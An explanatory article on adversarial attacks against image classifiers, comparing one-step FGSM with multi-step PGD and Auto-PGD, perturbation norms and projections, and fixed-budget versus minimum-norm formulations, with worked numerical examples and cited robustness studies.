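# One-step and multi-step adversarial attacks, and projected versus Lagrangian methods for finding perturbations

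## What an attack computes, and the two problems it can solve

An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to an input that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs by amounts that people can hardly see, and AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered picture in their figure an ostrich. Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when noise made the digits barely readable, but much smaller computed changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

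Researchers run such searches to measure how robust a model is and to produce examples for training a more robust one. Both uses require a quantity to maximize or minimize and a rule for which perturbations count as small.

### Class scores, losses and the input gradient

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a list of pixel values) and computes a score, called a logit, for each of k classes, z_1 to z_k. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_i exp(z_i). If y is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p_y, which is close to 0 when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0.

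The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j. It is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. The margin loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so an attacker wants either loss to be high.

Most of this literature assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. Training also uses gradients of the loss, but it takes them with respect to the weights while the inputs stay fixed. The white-box assumption deliberately favors the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) borrows it from cryptography, where a system has to stay secure even if everyone knows the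 algorithm.

With two classes the choice of loss makes no difference to where the maximum lies, because cross-entropy is then ln(1 + exp(−margin)) and the two losses rise together. With three or more classes they can disagree. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, show this with a tiny network of two inputs, a and b, and three scores:

z_0 = 0.2a + 0.8b, z_1 = 0.9a + 0.4b, z_2 = 0.3a + 0.9b.

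An input at (−0.15, 0.05) has correct class 0, and each coordinate can move by up to 0.1. Within this range, cross-entropy reaches its maximum of 1.090 at (−0.05, −0.05), where the network still predicts class 0. At (−0.05, 0.15), cross-entropy is lower, at 1.071, but the network predicts class 2. An attack that perfectly maximises cross-entropy would therefore fail, even though the range contains a misclassified point. The margin loss is highest at the second point, so maximising it finds the error.

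Something similar happens in real networks. Xia and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that some failed attacks raised cross-entropy as much as successful ones. In the ten failures with the largest rises, the model's confidence was spread over several wrong classes, none of which ranked highest. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared seven objectives for finding the smallest change to MNIST digits that would make a network misclassify them. With randomly chosen target classes, the average L2 change was 4.35 for a cross-entropy objective and 3.47 for a margin on the logits, and both had a success rate of 100%.

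### A running example

A linear classifier with two inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Let its margin be 3x_1 − 4x_2 + 1.5 and let the input be x = (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 1. Write w = (3, −4) for the weights. Adding a perturbation δ = (δ_1, δ_2) changes the margin to

1 + w·δ = 1 + 3δ_1 − 4δ_2,

and the classifier errs when this falls below 0. Cross-entropy at the unperturbed input is ln(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.313, and its input gradient points along −w = (−3, 4), so lowering the first coordinate and raising the second both increase the loss. The perturbation δ = (−0.1, 0.2), for instance, brings the margin to 1 − 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.1, which is an error.

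### How large is a perturbation?

Four measures of size are in common use. The values on the right are for δ = (−0.1, 0.2).

| Size | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest absolute change to any coordinate | 0.2 |
| L2 | the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes | about 0.224 |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 |
| L0 | the number of coordinates that change at all | 2 |

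L0 is not strictly a norm, but researchers treat it as one. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count the changed pixels rather than the changed colour values, of which each pixel has three.

A perturbation's L∞ size never exceeds its L2 size, and its L2 size never exceeds its L1 size, so at equal ε the L∞ condition admits the most perturbations. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives this as the reason why so many studies adopt L∞. That reason is a little weak, since studies can use a different ε for each norm. Common budgets for CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, are 8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.74 and an L1 size of about 96, both far above the budgets for those norms.

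Whatever the norm, the attacked input must also be a valid input. For images scaled this way, this means 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every coordinate i, so a fully white pixel can only get darker. Papers call this the box constraint. Image files also store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding to them can undo a very small perturbation. Carlini and Wagner rounded their results and repaired the damaged ones before counting successes. In the running example, the input is in the middle of the range, so the box constraint doesn't affect changes below 0.5.

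None of these norms captures what people see as a small change. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting highly limited, but they defend it, arguing that a model that fails in this setting will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

### The fixed-budget problem and the minimum-norm problem

An attacker wants a high loss and a small perturbation, but beyond some point, raising the loss requires a larger perturbation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares more than 100 attack implementations. It describes the task as one optimisation problem with both aims, then groups attacks by which aim they turn into a constraint.

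The fixed-budget problem sets a limit on size and asks for the most damage:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1,

where θ stands for the model's weights. The minimum-norm problem requires an error and asks for the smallest change that produces one:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to the model misclassifying x + δ and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1.

Szegedy and colleagues posed the second problem with a specific wrong class as the goal, which makes the attack targeted. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Fixed-budget attacks have two confusingly opposite names. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls them "minimum-confidence" attacks, while *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls them "maximum-confidence" attacks. The first name refers to confidence in the correct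 class, and the second to confidence in the wrong one.

In the running example, both problems have exact answers. Under an L∞ budget of ε, changing the first coordinate can reduce the margin by at most 3ε and changing the second by at most 4ε, so the lowest reachable margin is 1 − 7ε. This is 0.3 at ε = 0.1, so no allowed perturbation causes an error, and −0.4 at ε = 0.2, so at least one does. The answer to the minimum-norm problem is the budget at which the lowest margin reaches zero, 1/7 or about 0.143, although an error strictly requires a slightly larger perturbation.

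Over a test set, the fixed-budget problem is used to measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε. The minimum-norm problem gives a distance for each input, and papers usually report the mean or median of these distances. Cinà and colleagues point out that the median is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

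The distances give a whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, since robust accuracy at each ε is the fraction of inputs whose distance exceeds it. A fixed-budget run gives one point on that curve. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) argues that one point is not enough to rank models, and its evidence is fairly strong. It ranks 20 CIFAR-10 models at a range of L2 budgets with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that serves as the standard benchmark test. Seventeen of the 20 moved by at least five places as the budget changed. Two models had robust accuracies of 71.1% and 58.9% at the usual budget of 0.5, but their order reversed at larger budgets. The choice of norm matters at least as much. A model trained against L∞ perturbations had 66.5% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 but 9.1% at an L1 budget of 12.

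The fixed-budget problem is still useful when a standard or threat model specifies a single ε, because the evaluator then needs only the result at that ε.

### What a failed attack leaves open

Robust accuracy depends on every allowed perturbation, and no one can try them all. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that evaluators count an input as robust when their attacks fail on it, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true one. One successful perturbation proves that an input is not robust, but when an attack fails, a better search might still succeed.

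An attack can easily miss an adversarial example that exists. In the running example, with ε = 0.2 in L∞, the allowed set is a square whose corners have margins of −0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.4. An attack that tried only the three corners with positive margins would make the input look robust when it isn't.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) measured how much published figures can overstate robustness. PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10, had 75% accuracy under its original evaluation, but stronger attacks reduced this to below 10%. The accuracy of a denoising defence on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, fell from 75% to 0%. The paper contrasts this with ordinary test error, which can be estimated without bias from a sample of test inputs. An attack-based estimate of worst-case performance can err only by making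 the model look more robust than it is.

Minimum-norm attacks have the same bias. Any distance they return is at least the true minimum, so the curve built from those distances lies on or above the true one, and extra computation can only lower it. Scionis and colleagues therefore propose rejecting a new model without further computation if its curve after an attack that uses little compute already lies below an established model's curve after one that uses much more. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound and an attack outside their collection might lower it further.

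Only a proof can give a lower bound on a network's robustness. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but note that most proof methods at the time worked only for networks designed with the proof in mind.

### The attack inside adversarial training

Ordinary training picks weights that make the average loss small on the inputs as they are. Adversarial training first lets an attack change each input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

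minimise over θ the average, over pairs (x, y), of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over allowed δ.

The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget problem, solved again for each training input at the current weights. The outer minimisation is normal training on the resulting perturbed inputs. The formula is attractive because if the true inner maximum is small for an input, no allowed perturbation of that input can fool the model. In practice, an attack estimates this maximum and may fall short of it, so a small loss under the attack does not guarantee that every allowed perturbation will fail.

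An attack's computation time matters more in training than in evaluation. An evaluator attacks each test input once and can use thousands of gradient computations. A training run repeats the attack at every weight update, and a ten-step attack adds about ten forward and backward passes through the network each time.

### Two separate choices

Attacks differ in how many gradient steps they take. A one-step attack such as FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) computes the input gradient once and moves every coordinate by ε. A multi-step attack takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of steps.

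Attacks also differ in how they keep the perturbation small. Some use projection, which replaces any point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it, as PGD (projected gradient descent) does after each step. Others add the size of the perturbation to the objective as a weighted term. The weight is either fixed during a run (a penalty attack) or adjusted until the perturbation meets the constraint (a Lagrange multiplier).

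Historically, attacks have mostly used projection for the fixed-budget problem and weighted terms for the minimum-norm problem, but this pairing is not necessary. For example, an attack called DDN solves the minimum-norm problem by searching within a norm limit and shrinking the limit as it succeeds. The number of steps and the treatment of the constraint interact in one place, because squared L2 distance has zero gradient at δ = 0. A penalty of that kind therefore has no effect on the first step from the original input and begins to matter at the second.

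The name "projected gradient descent" can mislead. In most papers on attacks, the method raises the loss by adding a multiple of the gradient's sign, and Mądry and colleagues justify "descent" by describing it as descent on the negative of the loss. In a targeted attack, the method does descend, because the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen wrong class. Uesato and colleagues define a margin for the attack to minimise but print an update with the wrong sign, which adds the margin's gradient instead of subtracting it. Carlini and Wagner use "projected gradient descent" to mean clipping pixels back into the valid range, with no budget ε.

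## One-step attacks and the linear approximation behind them

A one-step attack treats the loss near an input as a linear function of the perturbation. The fixed-budget problem is hard to solve for a real network, but it has an exact solution with a one-line derivation when the loss is linear.

Let g be the input gradient of the loss at x. The first-order Taylor expansion is

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ,

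where g·δ = g_1δ_1 + … + g_nδ_n for an input with n coordinates. The attacker controls only δ, so the task is to make g·δ as large as possible.

Under an L∞ budget, each coordinate can move anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The product g_iδ_i is largest when δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i, and it then equals ε|g_i|. Choosing every coordinate this way gives

δ = ε · sign(g), with a predicted gain in loss of ε(|g_1| + … + |g_n|) = ε‖g‖₁.

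*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. Clipping the result to the valid pixel range still solves the linear problem exactly, because that range, like the L∞ limit on the perturbation, constrains each pixel separately.

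### Other norms and the smallest perturbation

The same argument works for other norms. For a given L2 length, g·δ is largest when δ points in the same direction as g. Under an L1 budget, each unit of change to coordinate i increases g·δ by at most |g_i|, so the whole budget goes to the coordinate with the largest |g_i|. On images, the box constraint soon interferes with this. A pixel value with a range of 1 can't change by 12, so an attacker with an L1 budget of 12 has to move the coordinates with the largest |g_i| to their limits, one after another, until the budget is used up.

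Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) give the general rule in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. For a budget in the Lp norm, the predicted gain is ε times the Lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Lq is the dual norm of Lp. The last two columns show the rule applied to the running example, whose margin is 1 + 3δ_1 − 4δ_2.

| Budget | Perturbation | Predicted gain | Margin at ε = 0.1 | Smallest perturbation |
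|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ε · sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ | 0.3 | 1/7, about 0.143 |
| L2 | ε · g/‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| L1 | ε on the coordinate with the largest gradient | ε‖g‖∞ | 0.6 | 0.25 |

In the example, FGSM adds (−ε, ε), which lowers the margin to 1 − 7ε, the lowest possible for an L∞ perturbation of size ε. The margin is 0.3 at ε = 0.1 and −0.05, an error, at ε = 0.15. The smallest perturbation that brings the margin to zero has size equal to the original margin divided by the dual norm of the weights (3, −4). This size is 1/7 for L∞ and 1/5 for L2, where the perturbation is δ = (−0.12, 0.16).

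For a nonlinear network, the same division estimates the distance to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) recommends treating the boundary as flat near the input when designing efficient attacks, because its average curvature there is often low.

### Where one step is exact

FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation for any linear classifier with two classes. For such a classifier, maximising cross-entropy means minimising the margin, which is linear in the input. The gradient therefore has the same signs everywhere, so further steps cannot improve on the first. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

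With three or more classes, FGSM can miss an error within the budget even when the scores are linear. In the three-class example of Xia and colleagues, the cross-entropy gradient at the input is about (0.25, −0.09), so FGSM moves to (−0.05, −0.05), where cross-entropy is highest within the budget but the prediction is still correct. A step that increases the score difference z_2 − z_0 = 0.1a + 0.1b reaches the misclassified point (−0.05, 0.15). When scores are linear, taking one such step for each wrong class and checking every result will find an error if one exists within the budget.

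### Targeted steps and random starts

The targeted version picks a wrong class t and lowers the loss for that class:

δ = −ε · sign(g_t), where g_t is the input gradient of L(θ, x, t).

A common choice for t is the class the model scores lowest. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, call the resulting step the least-likely-class step. It raises the loss for the correct class only indirectly. With two classes, there is only one wrong class, so the targeted step is the same as FGSM.

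Tramèr and colleagues also introduced a version with a random first move. The attacker changes every coordinate by α, up or down at random, and computes the gradient at the new point x′. The second move uses what is left of the budget:

x′ = x + α · r, then x′ + (ε − α) · sign(g′),

where each coordinate of r is +1 or −1 with equal chance, g′ is the loss gradient at x′, and α is less than ε. The attack still computes only one gradient, and the two moves together never exceed ε in L∞.

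On a linear loss, the random move gains nothing on average, and it shortens the gradient step from ε to ε − α. In the running example with ε = 0.15 and α = 0.075, the four possible random moves lead to final margins of −0.05, 0.4, 0.55 and 1, so the attack succeeds one time in four, while plain FGSM always succeeds at this budget.

Tramèr and colleagues found that a random first move strengthened a one-step attack on all five ImageNet classifiers they tested, which could not happen if the loss were linear. They used the least-likely-class step at ε = 16/256 and spent half the budget on the random move. For the three classifiers with ordinary training, the random move raised error rates from 60.2% to 70.5%, from 69.6% to 80.0% and from 50.7% to 56.3%. The increases were larger for the two that had trained on one-step attacks, from 26.6% to 64.8% and from 21.4% to 37.5%. The paper's explanation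 is that the loss is less smooth very close to the data. The shorter gradient step might also help by overshooting less, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, though they had earlier been attributed to extreme nonlinearity. Suppose a linear unit has n weights with average magnitude m. FGSM changes its output by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input value moves by more than ε. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, 784 changes that are each too small to matter alone add up to 784εm. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all the weights have magnitude m, their total is typically about εm√784, or 28εm.

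Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected part of this argument by noting that a network's initial weights normally shrink like 1/√n as the number of inputs, n, grows. The damage should therefore grow like √n rather than n. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images at several sizes, from the original 32 pixels per side up to 256, enlarging the images by copying pixels. After training, the L1 norm of the gradient also grew like √n, but strong enough adversarial training removed the effect.

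The main evidence in 2014 was that the attack worked. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM gave a softmax classifier with no hidden layers an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the examples, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its predictions. The first result is little evidence about deep networks, since that classifier's logits are linear by design. The second is more relevant, but 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this budget by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits.

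"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" plots a maxout network's ten logits for one digit as ε varies along the FGSM direction, and describes the curves as conspicuously piecewise linear. A maxout network's logits are piecewise linear along any line, so the informative result is that the wrong predictions persisted over a wide range of ε.

### How the error grows with the budget

The next term of the Taylor expansion measures curvature. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of input coordinates, and let s = sign(g). The actual gain from FGSM is

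ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² sᵀHs + higher-order terms.

The first term grows with ε and the second with ε², so doubling the budget makes curvature twice as important relative to the gradient. The running example shows this in its cross-entropy loss:

| ε | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.094 | 0.107 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.188 | 0.241 | 0.053 |
| 0.2 | 0.377 | 0.600 | 0.223 |

The linear approximation's error roughly quadruples each time ε doubles. The error doesn't weaken the attack here, because the loss curves upwards and the direction of the step is still the best one.

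Downward curvature is worse for the attacker. Suppose that moving a single input coordinate by t raises the loss by 2t − 10t². With a budget of 0.2, FGSM moves the full distance. The linear approximation gives a gain of 0.4, but the actual gain is zero. Stopping at t = 0.1 would have gained 0.1. Curvature can also make the signs wrong. After a perturbation δ, the gradient of coordinate i is roughly g_i plus the sum of H_ijδ_j over all j. If that sum is larger in magnitude than g_i and has the opposite sign, coordinate i should now move the other way. This is most likely for coordinates with small gradients, which FGSM moves as far as all the others.

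The Hessian is a poor guide for networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. Their logits are linear within each of many small regions and bend only at the borders. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, use a measure that includes these bends:

γ(ε, x) = the largest value of |L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x, y) − g·δ| over all δ within the budget.

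Let g be the gradient of the loss at the original input, and let γ be the largest error of the linear approximation over all allowed perturbations. Then any allowed perturbation δ changes the loss by at most |g·δ| + γ. If each input coordinate can change by at most ε, the maximum gain in loss is at most ε‖g‖₁ + γ. FGSM gains at least ε‖g‖₁ − γ, so the loss it reaches is within 2γ of the maximum.

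### Are networks nearly linear within the budget?

Some evidence for near-linearity comes from plots of decision boundaries. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces such plots for a CIFAR-10 network around randomly chosen images, and the boundaries look approximately straight within ε of each image. Each plot shows only a two-dimensional slice, spanned by the gradient direction and one random direction, so it can miss bends in the thousands of other directions.

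Simon-Gabriel and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several methods and found that average gradient size almost determined how vulnerable each network was, even to multi-step attacks. They concluded that the first-order term dominates. But they limited perturbations to 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. At the usual 8/255, the second-order term would be about six times as large relative to the first.

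At a perturbation size of 16/256, Tramèr and colleagues found that the linear approximation was poor. On 1,000 test images, they compared the loss from a least-likely-class step with the loss from an iterative attack, which stood in for the unknown maximum. The one-step loss was 19% of the iterative loss for Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, and 7% for a version trained on one-step attacks. (They describe the first result as "within 19%" of the optimum, but they interpret the drop to 7% as a loss of linearity, so the figures must be ratios.) The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations, which would be 1 if the gradient's signs never changed, was 0.13 for the standard network and 0.02 for the other.

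Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the premise most directly. Their algorithm finds every point at which a piecewise-linear network bends along the line between two inputs. They applied it to lines from test images to their misclassified FGSM versions and found that the lines crossed many linear pieces. On one of their two image datasets, normally trained networks had more pieces per unit length in the FGSM direction than in a random direction. The median ratio was 1.36, and the middle half of the images had ratios between 0.99 and 1.76.

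A function with many bends can still be nearly linear if each bend is slight, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the rest of the line and found an average difference of more than 250%. They concluded that this falsifies the core assumption of the linear explanation. The difference rules out a nearly constant gradient, but it doesn't show that FGSM moves in a bad direction. If the gradient grew to 3.5 times its original length without changing direction, it would also differ by 250%, but FGSM's signs would be right all along the line.

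A successful FGSM attack proves that one corner of the allowed set is misclassified, but not that the loss is linear across the set or that this corner is the worst point in it. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) proved that one gradient step, tiny relative to the input, almost always flips the output's sign in high-dimensional networks with random weights. Their proof requires approximate linearity only along the gradient direction. The result covers networks before training, and the step follows the gradient itself rather than its signs.

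Training can make a network more or less linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss. But the effect depends on the number of attack steps used in training. Qin and colleagues measured γ on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and found that it was around 0.1 for networks trained against four or more steps, but around 10 for those trained against one or two. FGSM's loss is guaranteed to be within about 0.2 of the maximum when γ is 0.1, but when γ is 10 the guarantee is too loose to be useful, and a failed FGSM attack gives almost no information about whether damaging perturbations exist.

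## How projected gradient descent searches within a budget

FGSM takes every sign from one gradient, computed at the original input, so it misses any sign changes farther from that input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can adjust to those changes.

### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps T.

1. Start at δ = 0 or at a random perturbation within the budget.
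2. Compute g, the input gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add a step of size α to δ. The step is α · sign(g) for an L∞ budget and α · g/‖g‖₂ for an L2 budget.
4. Project δ, which means replacing it with the nearest perturbation in the allowed set.
5. If the loss at x + δ is the highest so far, store δ.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until T steps are complete, then return the stored perturbation.

Storing the best point adds almost no computation, because the next gradient computation already produces its loss. The algorithm is FGSM when T = 1, α = ε and the perturbation starts at zero.

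Line 3 uses the direction of the gradient but not its length, so every step covers a known distance. Mądry and colleagues say they take signs because this makes the step size simpler to choose.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the scheme, before it was called PGD, as the basic iterative method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), where they fed adversarial images to a classifier through a phone camera. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the formula for each iteration, a signed step followed by clipping every pixel to the budget and to the range from 0 to 255. According to *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), PGD differs from the basic iterative method only in its random start.

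### A case where FGSM picks the wrong corner

Suppose that changing two input coordinates raises the loss by

gain = δ_1 − 0.1δ_2 + 3δ_1δ_2,

and that each coordinate can move by up to 0.1. The gradient is (1 + 3δ_2, −0.1 + 3δ_1). At the original input this is (1, −0.1), so FGSM picks (0.1, −0.1) and gains 0.08. PGD from zero with a step size of 0.04 does better:

| Step | Gradient before the step | δ after projection | Gain |
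|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.1) | (0.04, −0.04) | 0.039 |
| 2 | (0.88, 0.02) | (0.08, 0) | 0.080 |
| 3 | (1, 0.14) | (0.1, 0.04) | 0.108 |
| 4 | (1.12, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.08) | 0.116 |
| 5 | (1.24, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.120 |

The second coordinate starts in the wrong direction, as in FGSM. After one step, δ_1 has grown enough to make the gradient in the second coordinate positive, so that coordinate reverses direction. In steps 3 and 5, a coordinate overshoots to 0.12 and the projection returns it to 0.1. The final gain of 0.12 is the maximum, because the gain is linear in each coordinate separately and so peaks at a corner, and the other three corners give 0.08, −0.06 and −0.14.

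### Projections for the four norms

A perturbation already within the budget stays as it is. The table shows what happens to a larger one, δ = (0.5, −0.3, 0.1).

| Norm | Projection | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | clip every coordinate to between −ε and ε | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2, 0.1) |
| L2 | multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ | 0.3 | about (0.25, −0.15, 0.05) |
| L1 | shrink every coordinate towards zero by the same amount τ, stopping at zero | 0.4 | (0.3, −0.1, 0) |
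| L0 | keep the ε largest coordinates and set the rest to zero | 1 | (0.5, 0, 0) |

The L1 projection first has to find τ. It sorts the absolute changes from largest to smallest, adds up the first k, subtracts ε and divides by k. τ is the result for the largest k at which the result is still below the kth change. In the example, k = 1 gives 0.1, k = 2 gives 0.2, and k = 3 gives 0.167, which is more than the third change of 0.1, so τ is 0.2. Sorting d coordinates takes on the order of d log d operations, far fewer than computing a gradient in a large network.

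The L0 projection may have several equally close solutions when coordinates tie. The average of two perturbations with few nonzero coordinates can have too many, so the set of allowed perturbations is not convex and the usual convergence theory for projected gradients doesn't apply.

### Why the pixel range needs care

For L∞, clipping to both the budget and the pixel range is still an exact projection. This is not generally true for L1 or L2, because the coordinates share the budget. When clipping to the pixel range shortens one coordinate's change, it frees budget that the others could have used.

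If the input is (0.9, 0.5), the L1 budget is 0.4 and the perturbation has grown to (0.5, 0.3), the L1 projection gives (0.3, 0.1). But the input's first coordinate can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches its maximum of 1, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.1), which uses only half the budget. The nearest perturbation that satisfies both constraints is (0.1, 0.3), which uses the whole budget.

Two earlier L1 versions of PGD projected and then clipped in this way. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, proved that this shortcut never gives a larger L1 size than the exact projection and gives a strictly smaller one under fairly weak conditions. Part of the allowed set is therefore out of the attack's reach. The exact method chooses τ so that

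the sum over i of max(0, min(|δ_i| − τ, r_i)) equals ε,

where r_i is how far pixel i can move in the direction of its change. If clipping alone brings the perturbation within the budget, as in the example, τ is zero. The calculation again takes on the order of d log d operations. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the exact projection improved nearly every attack that Croce and Hein ran, including both earlier ones.

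For L2, the exact projection multiplies all the changes by the same factor and then clips them. The factor is the one that gives the clipped perturbation a length of ε. The shortcut does less harm for L2 than for L1 because the usual L2 budget of 0.5 is much smaller than the L1 budget of 12.

The pixel range also affects the L1 step, which would otherwise change a single coordinate. Croce and Hein calculated that, for a reasonable range of budgets, the steepest step within the pixel range changes more than 2ε coordinates of a random image on average. At ε = 12 this is only a few dozen of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so progress is slow for an attack with 100 steps. Their attack instead starts by changing a fifth of the coordinates at a time and changes fewer as the best perturbation becomes sparser. A stronger variant spends the first 30% of its steps within a budget of 3ε, the next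 30% within 2ε and the rest within ε, projecting onto the smaller set whenever the budget shrinks.

### Step size and number of steps

If α times T is less than ε, a coordinate that starts at zero can't reach its limit. In the worked example, five steps of 0.01 end at (0.05, −0.03) with a gain of 0.049, which is smaller than FGSM's. Crossing from one limit to the other takes a distance of 2ε. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. The steps add up to 14/255, which is enough to reach either limit from the centre but just short of the 16/255 between the limits.

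Steps that are too large can jump back and forth across a peak without landing on it. The previous section used a coordinate whose gain is 2t − 10t², with a peak of 0.1 at t = 0.1. Signed steps of 0.04 from zero reach 0.08, then alternate between 0.12 and 0.08 forever, with a gain of 0.096 at both points. Extra steps don't help. Halving the step size does, because one step of 0.02 from either point lands on the peak.

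### Random starts and momentum

PGD climbs from wherever it starts, so it can end at a local maximum, a point that no small move improves. Changing the 3 in the worked example to 30 creates a second one:

gain = δ_1 − 0.1δ_2 + 30δ_1δ_2.

Steps of 0.04 starting from (0.05, 0.05) reach the best corner, (0.1, 0.1), where the gain is 0.39. Steps starting from (−0.05, −0.05) end at (−0.1, −0.1), where the gain is 0.21. Steps starting from zero alternate between zero and (0.04, −0.04), because both signs of the gradient flip there.

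Restarts deal with this by running PGD from several random points and counting the input as robust only if every run fails. On their adversarially trained MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy with one run of 40 steps and 90.4% with 20 such runs. They did not use restarts during training, because each input gets a new random start each time it comes up.

Momentum adds part of the previous move to the current one. In the last example, the attack that starts from zero no longer returns to its starting point if each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. Its second step ends at (0.02, −0.02), where both gradients are positive, and it reaches the best corner by the sixth step. Momentum reduces back-and-forth movement, but it doesn't guarantee this result in general.

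### Auto-PGD

A step size that suits one network can fail on another. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addresses this with Auto-PGD, which sets the step size during the run, so the user chooses only the number of steps.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to carry any coordinate from one limit to the other, and uses the 75/25 momentum mixture. It reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early phase has the longest time to explore. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

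- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best point it has found. The back-and-forth movement in the earlier examples would trigger the first condition, because only every second step raises the loss in the example with 30δ_1δ_2, and the loss stays at 0.096 in the one with 2t − 10t².

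Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD on 43 networks that other researchers had trained for L∞ robustness. For each network, they ran six fixed-step versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the margin loss. Most of the exceptions were networks on which the extreme step size of 2ε worked best. They attribute this to gradient masking, where the gradients are misleading, and PGD with such large steps behaves more like a random search.

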